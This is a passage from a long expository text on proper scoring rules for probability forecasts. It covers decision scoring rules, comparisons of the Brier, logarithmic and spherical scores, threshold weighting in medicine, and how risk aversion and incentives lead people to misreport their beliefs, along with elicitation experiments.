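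Choosing between several options raises the same difficulty, as Frongillo and Kash point out in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012), because the company sees the outcome only for the option it takes. Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that Brier's score can then reward the worse recommendation. In a version with two wells, one has an even chance of striking oil and the other is certain to be dry. The company drills the well the geologist recommends and pays her 1 minus the two-class Brier score for her forecast. She expects 0.5 if she recommends the promising well and 1 if she recommends the dry one, because she can predict the dry well's outcome with certainty.

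An honest forecaster expects to earn *G*(*p*), so if she can choose which event the company will test, she picks the one with the highest *G*. Under Brier's score, she picks an event with a probability near 0 or 1. Under the price list, *G* is *p*²/2, which rises with the probability of oil. She expects 0.125 from the promising well and nothing from the dry one, so she recommends the promising well. The price list differs from Brier's score only in its scale and in the bonus of one half when the event happens. The bonus made no difference when the event was rain, but here it gives her a stake in finding oil.

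Savage's remedy was business sharing, in which the company gives the geologist a small fraction of all its profits and losses and uses her probabilities in all its decisions. The company doesn't need to know whether there was oil at a site it never drilled, because its profit there is zero either way. A geologist with a 1% share who believes the probability of oil is 0.6 gives up an expected $2,000 if she talks the company out of drilling.

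Savage called this example overidealised because the geologist has to be sure that the managers will adopt her probabilities as their own. In most businesses the managers also face other uncertainties and use their own judgement, so nobody could write down the scoring rule that her shares imply. Savage thought an implicit rule would in principle be as effective as an explicit one, but he did not say how an expert could tell what it rewarded.

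### Why the expert has to own shares

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that Savage's remedy is essentially the only one if the company always follows the expert's recommendation. If an expert does best under a payment rule by recommending the best action and honestly reporting what she expects from it, the rule must give or sell her shares in the project.

In the simplest case, she reports *m* as the project's expected value, receives *m* shares and pays *m*²/2 for them. If she believes the action she recommends has an expected value of *μ*, her expected profit is *mμ* − *m*²/2. This is greatest when *m* = *μ*, where it equals *μ*²/2. So as long as the values are positive, she expects to earn more by recommending a better action. The company is again offering a price list, but the tickets now pay according to the project's success.

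Their result also shows that the company can give the geologist a strict incentive to reveal her recommendation and the expected value of the recommended action, but nothing else. Suppose one well is sure to yield $1 million, while another has an even chance of yielding $2 million or nothing. If the company values them equally, no rule of this kind can give her a strict incentive to say which sort she is recommending. Any extra reward for describing the risk correctly would sometimes lead her to recommend a more predictable well over a more valuable one. If a well can only succeed or fail, the company still learns the probability of success, because the expected value determines it. But the company has no way to reward her for honest forecasts about the wells she advises against.

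The same limits apply when the company consults several experts. It must not let any of them bet against the project, since they could then profit from its failure. It also can't pay them for how far they change its mind, as a prediction market pays traders for moving the price towards the truth. An expert whose evidence changes nothing may have to receive the same expected reward as one whose evidence changes the decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's stake in advance, based on how much the company would pay for the evidence she is likely to have.

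The company can learn more if it is willing to choose at random. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a scheme by Chen, Kash and colleagues in which the expert gives forecasts for every option, and the company takes each option with some probability above zero. It might drill the well that looks better 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. It scores her forecast for the well it drills with an ordinary proper rule, then divides the score by the probability of drilling that well. Her forecast for the less promising well is scored only 1% of the time, but that score is multiplied by 100, so her expected total is the same as if the company drilled both wells. This rewards her for giving honest probabilities for both. However, the company must sometimes drill a well that it expects to be worse, and must be prepared to multiply a score by 100. An oil company might accept that, but a hospital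 could hardly operate on randomly chosen patients to check a surgeon's forecasts.

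## Does it matter which proper scoring rule is used?

The choice among strictly proper rules doesn't matter for an ideal respondent. Savage observed that someone who knows her probabilities and wants the highest expected score gives the same answer under every such rule, however small the payments. In a passage that Sono reproduces, he called the search for the best rule "surprisingly unproductive" and concluded that any reason to prefer one must come from how real people depart from the ideal.

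One such departure is that thinking takes effort, so people think hardest where the reward is largest. Suppose a questioner badly wants to know whether the home team will win and is only mildly curious about a tie. Savage suggested offering two contracts: a small one that depends only on whether there is a tie, and a larger one on whether the home team wins, which pays nothing if there is a tie. Mathematically, the two add up to a single scoring rule, but separating them shows the respondent which question deserves more of her effort.

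The choice also matters when someone uses the scores to compare forecasters. Honest forecasters make different mistakes, and each rule weighs those mistakes differently.

### When the rules disagree

Suppose ten events all happen. Forecaster A gave each of them a probability of 0.68. Forecaster B gave nine of them a probability of 1 and the tenth 0.01.

| Rule | A | B | Better forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
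| Brier score (0 to 1, lower is better) | 0.102 | 0.098 | B |
| Logarithmic penalty, −ln *r* (lower is better) | 0.386 | 0.461 | A |
| Spherical score (higher is better) | 0.905 | 0.901 | A |

B's one mistake gets a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score, which is almost the maximum, and nine perfect forecasts make up for it. The same mistake gets a penalty of 4.6 under the logarithmic rule, whose penalties have no maximum. If B had said 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the average Brier score would have risen only to 0.100, still better than A's, while the average logarithmic penalty would have doubled to 0.92.

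MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares the three rules by how heavily they penalise a small error at different probabilities. The table gives the expected cost of a tiny error relative to the cost of the same error at 0.5:

| Correct probability | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 25 | 0.36 |

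The Brier score penalizes an error of a given size equally at every probability, while the logarithmic rule penalizes it most near 0 and 1, and the spherical rule most near 0.5. MacKay suggests that the spherical rule might suit finely balanced questions, such as whether a coin is slightly biased.

### Rare events

Suppose the evidence warrants a probability of 0.01 and a forecaster says 0.001. Her expected Brier score is worse by 0.009², or about 0.00008, the same as if she had said 0.491 when the right answer was 0.5. Her expected logarithmic penalty is worse by 0.014, which is 87 times the increase for saying 0.491 instead of 0.5. (Penalties can be compared only within a rule, because multiplying a rule by a positive constant leaves it proper.) An insurer would prefer the logarithmic rule, because the same error would lead it to sell flood cover at a tenth of its expected cost.

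Jewson argued in *The problem with the Brier score* that meteorologists should stop using it for this reason. In his example, an event has a probability of 1/10, one forecaster always says 0 and another always says 1/4. The first is off by 0.1 and the second by 0.15, so the Brier score favours the first, who calls the event impossible. The same happens if the probability is 1/1000 and the forecasts are 0 and 1/400. Jewson admits that the argument rests on intuition, but thinks most people would judge errors in small probabilities by ratios instead of differences.

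The logarithmic rule's stricter penalty doesn't make it much easier to tell forecasters apart on rare events. If one forecaster correctly gives a probability of 0.01 and another gives 0.001, we would need about 3,800 forecasts for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference in their Brier scores, and about 2,100 with the logarithmic rule.

Savage thought that no scoring rule would work as a cash incentive for probabilities of one in a million, such as those of particular disasters. Suppose an expert believes the probability is one in a million but reports one in ten million. For that error to cost her an expected dollar under the logarithmic rule, her penalty if the disaster happened would have to be about $1.6 million larger than if she had reported her true belief. People don't value sums like that in proportion to their size, so her answer would partly reflect her attitude to financial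 ruin.

Savage also considered asking about many cases at once. He could estimate that the next million American births would include about two sets of quadruplets, although nobody could usefully bet with him on whether one couple, the Smiths, would have them. But he called the relief this offers "largely illusory", because a real expert would take into account that Mrs Smith is a very young bride and herself a twin, and nobody could find enough similar mothers to count how often they have quadruplets.

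### A score as an average over decisions

Whether an error matters depends on what people do with the forecast. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to treat a patient who has a disease with probability *p*. She assigns a loss of *c* to an unnecessary treatment and 1 − *c* to a missed case. Her expected loss is (1 − *p*)*c* if she treats and *p*(1 − *c*) if she doesn't, so she should treat when *p* is above the threshold *c*. A threshold of 0.05 means that she considers a missed case 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

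In *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), Mark Schervish showed that every sufficiently regular proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of these losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the one-number Brier score has a weight of 2 at every threshold, and the logarithmic rule has a weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) at threshold *c*. The same functions gave the number of tickets at each price in Savage's scheme.

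Suppose a forecaster says 0.7 and the patient turns out to be healthy. Every doctor with a threshold below 0.7 has treated unnecessarily and lost her own *c*. Adding up these losses with a weight of 2 gives

∫₀^0.7 2*c* d*c* = 0.7² = 0.49

which is the Brier penalty. If the patient is ill, the doctors with thresholds above 0.7 have missed the case, and their losses add up to 0.3² = 0.09. The Brier score is thus twice the average loss of users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The logarithmic rule gives the thresholds between 0.01 and 0.10 nearly seven times as much weight as an equally wide band around 0.5. As Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out, the percentage of correct forecasts puts all its weight on 0.5, which is why it made Finley's tornado forecasts look worthless.

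In Jewson's example, a forecast of 0 misleads users with thresholds below 0.1, who should act but don't. A forecast of 1/4 misleads users with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.25, who act when they shouldn't. If thresholds are evenly spread, the second group loses more in total. The Brier score therefore ranks the two forecasts correctly for that population as a whole, but incorrectly for anyone who takes cheap precautions against rare disasters.

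A flood manager whose barrier costs little to close might close it once the probability of a flood passes a threshold somewhere between 0.02 and 0.10. Only 8% of the Brier score's weight falls in that range, so a forecaster can earn a better score by making distinctions that don't affect the manager's decision. *Probability Contracts* (2026) gives an example in which language models answer the same question through two different interfaces. Averaging a model's two answers always improves the expected Brier score by a quarter of the squared difference between them, compared with picking one at random. But in 3 of 20 combinations of model and decision cost, the averaged answer led to larger losses.

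### The dispute in medicine

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) made this objection in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. In their example, 20% of patients have a dangerous disease that is easily cured if caught early. One test detects 95% of cases but gives false alarms for half of the healthy patients. The other detects half of the cases but gives false alarms for 5% of the healthy patients.

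| Per 1,000 patients | Sensitive test | Specific test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases found (of 200) | 190 | 100 |
| False alarms (of 800) | 400 | 40 |
| Brier score, counting results as 1 or 0 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Brier score, using the share of patients with each result who are ill | 0.139 | 0.117 |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 0.05 | 0.169 | 0.098 |

Net benefit is the share of patients treated correctly minus *c*/(1 − *c*) times the share treated unnecessarily. For the sensitive test this is 0.19 − 0.40/19 = 0.169. Assel and colleagues consider it obvious that a doctor should prefer this test, yet the other test gets the better Brier score however they calculate it.

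The example somewhat exaggerates the harm, because it assumes that doctors always act on the test result. About 12% of patients with a negative result on the specific test are ill. A doctor with a threshold of 0.05 who knew this would treat them too, and treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.158. The sensitive test is still better, but by much less. At a threshold of 0.20 the two tests have the same net benefit, and at higher thresholds the specific test has more. The Brier score favours the specific test because it puts most of its weight on those higher thresholds.

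Flores and colleagues accept that averaging over implausible thresholds is a mistake, but they propose narrowing the range rather than abandoning the Brier score. If only thresholds between 0.05 and 0.20 are plausible, the scorer raises every forecast below 0.05 to 0.05 and lowers every forecast above 0.20 to 0.20. The scorer then calculates the Brier score and subtracts the score that perfect forecasts would get under the same limits. The result is proportional to the average loss over that range.

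The choice of scoring rule can change which model ranks first. Doctors disagree about whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen at a breast cancer risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. In a comparison of models that predict this risk, one tuned to a threshold of 2% had a Brier score of 0.0415, against 0.0263 for its three rivals (lower is better). When the score covered only thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, that model came first, with 0.000545 against 0.000662. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes a more general version that lets the scorer weight each threshold to suit the clinic.

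Narrowing the range of thresholds leaves the rule proper but no longer strictly proper. A forecaster who believes that a patient's risk is 5% gets the same score by saying 50%, since both are above every threshold that counts. The rule is then acceptable for choosing a model for a single decision, but it is a poor way to find out what somebody believes.

Guidance on evaluating medical prediction models has moved towards recommending several measures. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures. Those it lists as essential include a calibration plot and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, but not the Brier score. Hoessly suggests keeping the Brier score and reporting net benefit alongside it.

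An airport for which missed fog is worse than a false alarm could ask forecasters for honest probabilities and take precautions even when the probability of fog is low. A verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, notes that airports may want forecasters to predict fog too often, which squared-error scores punish harshly. It adds that the hit rate, the share of foggy occasions that were forecast, may be more useful, but a forecaster can get a perfect hit rate by predicting fog every day.

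### The logarithmic rule and its infinite penalty

In *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, Benedetti (2010) argued for the logarithmic score because it is the only score that meets three requirements: scores for separate forecasts should add up, the score should depend only on the probability given to what happened, and the rule should be strictly proper. Benedetti treats the Brier score for single events as an approximation to the logarithmic score.

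The second requirement, locality, is the one open to question. Shuford and his colleagues found that it singles out the logarithmic rule only when there are more than two possible outcomes. MacKay illustrates what happens without it. Before a football match that Brazil goes on to win, one person gives win, draw and loss probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives 0.55, 0.45 and 0. On Brier's original formula, where lower is better, they score 0.38 and 0.405, so the person who thought a Brazilian win less likely does better. MacKay finds this rather unfair. But Savage thought it sensible to treat some wrong outcomes as nearer misses than others, which a local rule can't do.

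A better argument for the logarithm comes from gambling. Suppose a bettor repeatedly stakes the share of her money that makes it grow fastest. The logarithm of the factor by which her money grows is then the difference between her logarithmic score and the bookmaker's. If she stakes everything on an outcome that doesn't happen, she goes bankrupt and can't bet again, which is what the infinite penalty represents.

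Few forecasters are in that position, and one false certainty makes their average score infinitely bad, however good their other forecasts are. Scorers therefore usually set a floor on the probabilities they score. Decision Science News' *Score with scoring rules* (2009) reports that the decision theorist Robert Winkler, in experiments published in 1971, penalised any probability below 0.001 as if it were 0.001. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training language models to forecast events, shows that such a floor makes the rule improper, a flaw that Shuford and Brown accepted in their test score. With a floor of 0.001, anyone who believes an event's probability is below about 0.0027 can expect a better score by calling the event impossible.

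Savage's suggested version avoids this by forbidding respondents to name probabilities below 0.001. Someone who thinks the probability is 0.002 can't claim certainty and does best to say 0.002. People who think it is below 0.001 have to say 0.001, so the questioner learns only that their probability is no higher than that.

The floor can also change which forecaster scores better. Suppose one forecaster claims certainty 100 times and is wrong once, while another says 0.9 for the same events. With a floor of 0.001, the first has the lower average log penalty, 0.07 against 0.13. With the floor of 10⁻¹⁵ in *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting readable rules from statistical models, the first forecaster's penalty rises to 0.35 and the second's stays at 0.13. The Brier score needs no floor, which is why *RCProb* also reports it and why *AlphaBet* can use it for training without one.

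### Scoring a whole distribution

A respondent who gives a distribution for a city's population has in effect answered a yes-or-no question for every number *x*: is the population at or below *x*? The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the one-number Brier score to each of these answers and adds up the results. If *F*(*x*) is the probability she gives to a population of at most *x*, and *y* is the true figure, then

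CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*y* ≤ *x*])² d*x*

where 1[*y* ≤ *x*] is 1 if the true figure is at or below *x* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. James Matheson and Robert Winkler developed families of rules for such distributions in *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*, published in 1976, when most work on scoring rules still dealt with lists of separate outcomes.

The respondent whose median was 800,000 gave quartiles of 600,000 and 1,100,000. If the city has 900,000 inhabitants, she gave a probability of 0.25 to something false at *x* = 600,000 and 0.75 to something true at *x* = 1,100,000, so the penalty at both points is 0.0625. If we join her five fractiles with straight lines and add up the penalties at every *x*, her score is about 130,000 people.

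The score is in people because, as Gneiting and Raftery note, the CRPS generalises the absolute error. Someone who says "800,000" with certainty scores 100,000, the distance to the truth, and narrowly beats her. But if the city had two million inhabitants, that person would score 1,200,000 and she would score about 750,000.

The logarithmic rule also extends to distributions, where it scores the logarithm of the respondent's probability density at the true value. *Choosing a scoring rule for verification of forecast probability distributions* (Moskaitis, 2010) describes the logarithmic rule and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) as strictly proper and in common use. They differ in how they treat near misses. Suppose a population is 900,000, and one person is certain that it is between 850,000 and 890,000, while another is certain that it is between 3.00 and 3.04 million. Both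 gave the true value a density of zero, so the logarithmic rule gives both an infinite penalty. The CRPS gives the first person a penalty of about 23,000 and the second a penalty of about 2.1 million.

When questions differ in scale, a few of them can dominate the average CRPS, as errors about a few giant cities can in a set of a hundred cities. The logarithmic rule doesn't have this problem, because changing the units shifts everyone's score by the same amount.

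The CRPS also gives every value of *x* the same weight, which may not suit a flood manager who cares only about river levels near the top of the embankment. She can give those levels more weight and the rule will still be proper, as long as the weights don't depend on the level the river actually reaches. If she scored only the years when the river flooded, forecasters would do best to predict a flood every year.

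## When do incentives pull the stated number away from the belief?

The proof that a proper rule rewards honesty assumes that the respondent wants the highest expected score. Someone who dislikes risk, stands to gain from the event or has to beat a rival wants something else, and may do better by stating a number she doesn't believe.

### Shading towards the middle

Suppose a respondent believes the probability of rain is 0.8, and a version of Brier's rule sets her payment. If she reports *r*, she gets 1 − (1 − *r*)² dollars if it rains and 1 − *r*² dollars if it stays dry. Honestly reporting 0.8 earns her 96 cents if it rains and 36 cents if it stays dry, for an average of 84 cents given her belief, and no other report has a higher average.

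Most people would give up a little of the average to narrow that gap. Economists describe this risk aversion with a utility function, which says how much a person values each sum of money. If hers is the square root, $4 is worth only twice as much to her as $1, and she wants the highest value of

0.8√(1 − (1 − *r*)²) + 0.2√(1 − *r*²)

The expression peaks at about *r* = 0.74, where 0.8(1 − *r*)/√(1 − (1 − *r*)²) equals 0.2*r*/√(1 − *r*²). With that report she earns 93 cents if it rains, 3 cents less than with an honest report, and 45 cents if it doesn't, 9 cents more. Because rain is the likelier outcome, her average payment falls, but by less than half a cent.

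According to Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy showed in 1970 that, for particular utility functions, risk-averse people report probabilities that are too even and risk-seeking people report probabilities that are too extreme. In *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) proved more generally that, with two outcomes and the usual proper rules, a risk-averse person's best report lies between her belief and 0.5, and is closer to 0.5 the more risk-averse she is.

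Suppose someone's dislike of a given gamble doesn't depend on how rich she is. Under the logarithmic rule, she reports her true odds raised to the power 1/(1 + *αb*), where *α* measures her risk aversion and *b* is the size of the payments. If *αb* is 1, she reports odds of 4 to 1 as 2 to 1, so a belief of 0.8 becomes a report of 0.67.

With three or more outcomes, risk aversion can even reverse the ranking of two projects. Under the logarithmic rule with *αb* = 1, the same respondent reports probabilities in proportion to the square roots of her beliefs. Imagine a project that can earn $100, $1 or nothing:

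| | Her beliefs | Her report | Expected earnings from her report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project A | 0.70, 0, 0.30 | 0.60, 0, 0.40 | $60.40 |
| Project B | 0.70, 0.05, 0.25 | 0.54, 0.14, 0.32 | $53.80 |

B is the better project because it sometimes earns $1 when A earns nothing. A manager who took her reports at face value would choose A.

Savage hoped to avoid this problem by keeping payments small, because he thought it reasonable to treat people as indifferent to risk "if only moderate sums of money are involved" (quoted in Carvalho). Smaller payments reduce the bias of the respondent in the formula, whose report rises from 0.67 to 0.78 when *αb* is cut from 1 to 0.1. But the respondent with the square-root utility reports 0.74 whether the top payment is $1 or $1,000. *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of elicitation methods by Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), cites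 a proof by Armantier and Treich that smaller payments reduce the bias only if relative risk aversion rises with the stakes. In Armantier and Treich's experiment, relative risk aversion rose with the stakes, and the bias was smaller when the payments were low.

Her best report also depends on whether she considers the payment by itself. If she adds it to $10 already in her pocket, her best report is almost exactly 0.80. But experiments have found substantial risk aversion over a few dollars, so many people seem to consider such payments by themselves.

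Small payments also give her little reason to think, which left Savage with a dilemma. Raising the top payment from $1 to $1,000 raises the average cost of misreporting by 0.1 from 1 cent to $10, which might be worth some effort to avoid. But it also widens the gap between her good and bad outcomes to $600, which makes her want insurance.

### A stake in the event

A respondent who gains or loses from the event itself can use her forecast as insurance. Suppose the square-root respondent is a farmer who will earn an extra $1 if it rains. Additional money is now worth more to her if it stays dry, so her best report falls from 0.74 to 0.68. If rain is worth $10 to her, her best report is 0.51, although she still believes the probability of rain is 0.8. If she instead earns an extra $1 when it stays dry, she overstates her belief at 0.82. A questioner who doesn't know about her stake in the weather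 can't tell whether her answer is above or below her belief.

This kind of hedging requires risk aversion. A farmer who cared only about her average income would report 0.8 in every case, because her forecast has no effect on the crop. In laboratory games, the experimenter can also prevent hedging by choosing at random whether to pay for the game or for the forecast. A company can't do this with an employee whose bonus depends on the product she is assessing. *Probabilistic Forecasts and Reproducing Scoring Systems* (Brown, 1970) lists conflicts of interest among the reasons proper rules might fail in political and military forecasting.

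### Prizes and pass marks

In a contest with a single prize, coming second earns no more than coming last, so a forecaster can gain by stating a probability she doesn't believe. Suppose ten people forecast five unrelated events, and the lowest average Brier penalty wins. All ten believe that each event has a probability of 0.7. If they all report 0.7, they tie, and each can expect a tenth of the prize. But if one of them reports 0.75 every time, she beats the other nine whenever at least four of the events happen, which has a probability of 0.53. Her expected penalty rises by only 0.0025. She could also report 0.65 and win whenever three or fewer happen. Once the others see the advantage of differing from the group, she has to move further from 0.7.

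Shuford and Brown expected prizes to make students overstate their probabilities, because a terrible score leaves a student no worse off than a mediocre one. If the prize goes only to a perfect score, a student should claim certainty on every question, however little she knows.

They also analysed pass marks, using a test of 20 two-answer questions under their logarithmic score, which gives 15 points for a right answer stated with certainty. A student believes her favoured answer to each question has a 0.8 probability of being right, and she needs about 8.7 points to pass. If she reports 0.8, she needs 14 right answers to pass and has a 9% chance of failing. If she reports 0.6, she gains less from right answers but loses less from wrong ones, so she needs only 12 right answers and has a 1% chance of failing.

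A high pass mark has the opposite effect. If the pass mark is 180 points, a student who reports honestly must get all 20 questions right, and her chance of passing is 1.2%. If she reports 0.9 instead, she can get one question wrong and still pass, which raises her chance to 6.9%.

The best single number to report on such a test is the one that would give a student who believed it an expected score equal to the pass mark. Shuford and Brown pointed out that this number doesn't depend on the student's actual belief. She can sometimes do better by reporting different numbers on different questions. A student who knows nothing scores zero if she admits it, but if the pass mark is 15, she can pass half the time by claiming certainty on one question and admitting ignorance on the rest. On a real test, where a student is surer of some answers than others, Shuford and Brown thought her reports would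 still vary with her beliefs, though they had no proof.

Ordinary tests don't have this problem. Shuford and Brown proved that if the questions are independent, ticking the most likely answer gives the best chance of reaching any pass mark. They suspected that this was why testers habitually ignored prizes and cutoffs. They advised making rewards proportional to the score, or at least not telling students beforehand how many questions there would be or how hard they would be.

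Concern for reputation can pull forecasts away from beliefs, as a prize can, even when nobody scores the forecasts. Carvalho cites a 2013 study by Nakazono of the committee that sets US interest rates. Its governors tended to forecast close to the previous consensus and its other members far from it, and Nakazono concluded that both groups were forecasting strategically. Differences in what the two groups knew might produce a similar pattern.

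### Paying in chances instead of money

The questioner could in principle correct for risk aversion by adjusting the payments to the respondent's utility function, but he rarely knows it. Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, proved that when he doesn't, no rule that pays fixed sums of money can guarantee an honest probability. The questioner sees only whether the event happened, and he can't use this to control for both her belief and her attitude to risk.

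Their way out, which goes back to a 1961 paper by Cedric Smith, is to let the score determine the chance of winning a fixed prize:

1. The respondent reports *r*, and the questioner waits for the outcome.
2. He works out her score, which is 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the event happened and 1 − *r*² if it didn't.
3. He draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays her $8 if it is below her score.

She can now end up with only $8 or nothing. Whatever her utility function, she should want the best chance of the $8, so the square-root respondent should report 0.8 after all. Hossain and Okui called this the binarized scoring rule in a 2013 paper, and it soon became the preferred method in experimental economics. The table shows the chances it gives to someone who believes 0.8:

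| Report | Chance of $8 if the event happens | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The binarized rule doesn't remove hedging. If the farmer earns an extra $10 when it rains, another $8 is worth less to her in rain than in dry weather, so her best report is about 0.60.

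### Matching and correcting

Another solution is to compare the event with a lottery. The respondent names a probability *r*, and the questioner draws a number *q* at random between 0 and 1. If *q* is above *r*, she gets a lottery that pays $8 with probability *q*. Otherwise she gets $8 if the event happens. This is the earlier list of 100 rows without the rows written out, and honesty is best for the same reason. For example, if she believes 0.8 but says 0.7, a draw of 0.75 gives her a 75% chance of $8 instead of a bet she thinks has an 80% chance of paying the same amount.

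Healy prefers the list because it is easier for the respondent, who only has to pick the option she likes better in each row. Under the binarized rule she has to combine her own belief with the chances on offer, as in 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36% = 84%, and people have generally done this badly in experiments. The weakness of matching is that it penalizes mistakes even less. Misreporting by 0.1 lowers her chance of the prize by half a percentage point, compared with a full point under the binarized rule.

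A third approach lets people distort their answers and then corrects the distortion, without the questioner needing to know its cause. Theo Offerman and colleagues proposed it in 2009, and Schlag and colleagues describe the steps. The questioner first asks about events with known chances, such as throws of two ten-sided dice, and records what the respondent reports for each. If she reports 0.74 when the chance is 0.80, he later treats her report of 0.74 for an oil well as a belief of 0.80.

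Risk aversion may not be the only reason people report a number that differs from their belief. Many people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Carvalho proved that such people misreport even when the questioner has adjusted the rule perfectly to their utility function. With a typical amount of this distortion (a parameter of 0.61 in a formula by Tversky and Kahneman), someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 would report 0.61. Offerman's correction has the advantage of covering both causes.

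The method fails, however, when different beliefs lead to the same report. Offerman and colleagues found that many people said 0.5 for a range of middling probabilities, so we can't infer their exact belief from that answer. The preliminary questions also take time, so the method is worthwhile mainly for someone who will assess many events.

### What happened when people saw the payments

All these fixes work only if people understand the payments and respond as the theory predicts. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested this for the binarized rule by asking students about probabilities they already knew. In each of ten rounds, a student learned the chance, such as 8 in 10, that the computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one. The student then stated the probability that the urn was red, with $8 at stake. Any answer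 other than the known chance counted as a false report.

Everyone was told that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning. The groups, each of 59 or 60 students, differed in what else they were given. One group saw a description of the procedure, the chances of winning for every possible answer, and the results after each round. A second group had all this and a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning. A third had only the verbal description, and a fourth had no details.

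| What students learned | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance wasn't 0.5 | Of which towards 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full details | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3 points |
| Full details and calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9 points |
| Verbal description only | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8 points |
| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8 points |

Half of the students without details reported the known chance every time, against 15% of those with full details. False reports in the fully informed group were off by 17 percentage points on average. Some students explained that they chose the 50% row of the table because it gave them a 75% chance of the $8 whichever urn came up. They overlooked that reporting the known chance would have given them an 84% chance overall.

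The calculator's effect suggests that some of the false reports came from trouble with arithmetic. Danz and colleagues roughly estimate that a quarter of the fully informed group's false reports came from failing to combine the chances, and 37% from some other feature of the incentives. The remaining 38% would have occurred anyway. Students' attitudes to risk, measured separately, didn't predict who misreported. This casts some doubt on older studies that took shading under money payments as a sign of risk aversion, because people shade their reports in much the same way when risk aversion gives them no reason to.

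Another 60 students started without details but saw their chances of winning after each round. Their false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two. In those last two rounds, when the known chance wasn't 0.5, 27.5% of answers were too extreme and only 8.7% had moved towards the middle. Learning about the payments made these students less accurate but not more cautious, so the figures only partly support Danz and colleagues' view that the result confirms the pull towards the centre.

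Danz and colleagues then removed the question about belief. They offered 162 people a choice among 11 pairs of chances like those in the payment table and told them the chance for red would count with a probability of 20% or 30%. Most people didn't choose the best pair. At 20%, half of them chose a pair that was too even.

To see whether this could mislead researchers, they repeated a well-known 2007 experiment on gender and competition, in which men were more confident than women of winning an arithmetic tournament. Without payment details, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women did, after allowing for performance. With full details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. This is much weaker evidence than the urn experiment, because the two groups had only 74 and 68 students and the difference between the two gaps is about 1.4 times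 its standard error, so chance could account for it.

### Replies and later experiments

One objection to the binarized rule is that it tempts people to hedge, because a slightly more cautious report loses little in the likely case and gains a lot in the unlikely one. Healy replies that every proper scoring rule must do this. For honesty to be the best report at a belief of 0.8, the gain in the unlikely case has to be four times the loss in the likely one. At 0.95, it has to be 19 times as large. When Danz and colleagues tested the ordinary quadratic rule, with 60 people in each group, full details again raised the rate of false reports, from 26% to 39% when the known chance wasn't 0.5.

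Healy's lists avoid showing people the two payments side by side. But Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that false reports also increased under lottery matching when people saw the incentives, and attributed this to misunderstanding. People spent the same amount of time on the task whether or not they saw the incentives, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, reviewed the wider experimental literature and concluded that the incentives in the most popular elicitation methods discourage honest answers.

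The students who received no details still had $8 at stake, so the experiment tested hiding the arithmetic, not removing the money. It therefore doesn't show that questioners should stop paying. Danz and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which paid questions gave better results than unpaid ones, and others in which proper rules did better than improper ones. The measures of success varied, and included how close the answers came to what happened and how well they fitted people's own choices.

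The best-supported arrangement is therefore to pay people, tell them plainly that honesty gives them the best chance, and show the formula only to those who ask. Only one of the 60 students in the group without details asked. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about withholding the formula, since incentives that work only when nobody examines them are hardly working as intended. It would also be difficult to keep the formula from a professional forecaster, because she would see her payments for years, and ten rounds were enough to change the students' answers. Nor does withholding it help when the respondent has an outside stake or is competing in a contest, because she already understands her interests.

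Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less information. The 2007 gender experiment paid people $1 for correctly guessing their rank in a group of four. People can't hedge their answer to that question, and a later study with 263 people used it and again found men much more confident than women. The answer isn't a probability, but many decisions don't require one. An oil company that should drill if the probability of oil is above 0.4 can offer its geologist a choice between a prize if there is oil and a 40% chance of the same prize. If she has no other stake in the well, her choice shows whether she thinks the probability is above or below 0.4.

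## How far off are stated probabilities, and does practice help?

People who have no reason to misreport their beliefs can still be badly wrong about how much they know. In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, a draft from 1969, Alpert and Raiffa measured how wrong such people were and tested whether training helped. The draft went unpublished for years, but Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, called it "surely the most referenced rough draft in the literature of decision making".

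### Ranges meant to miss 2% of the time

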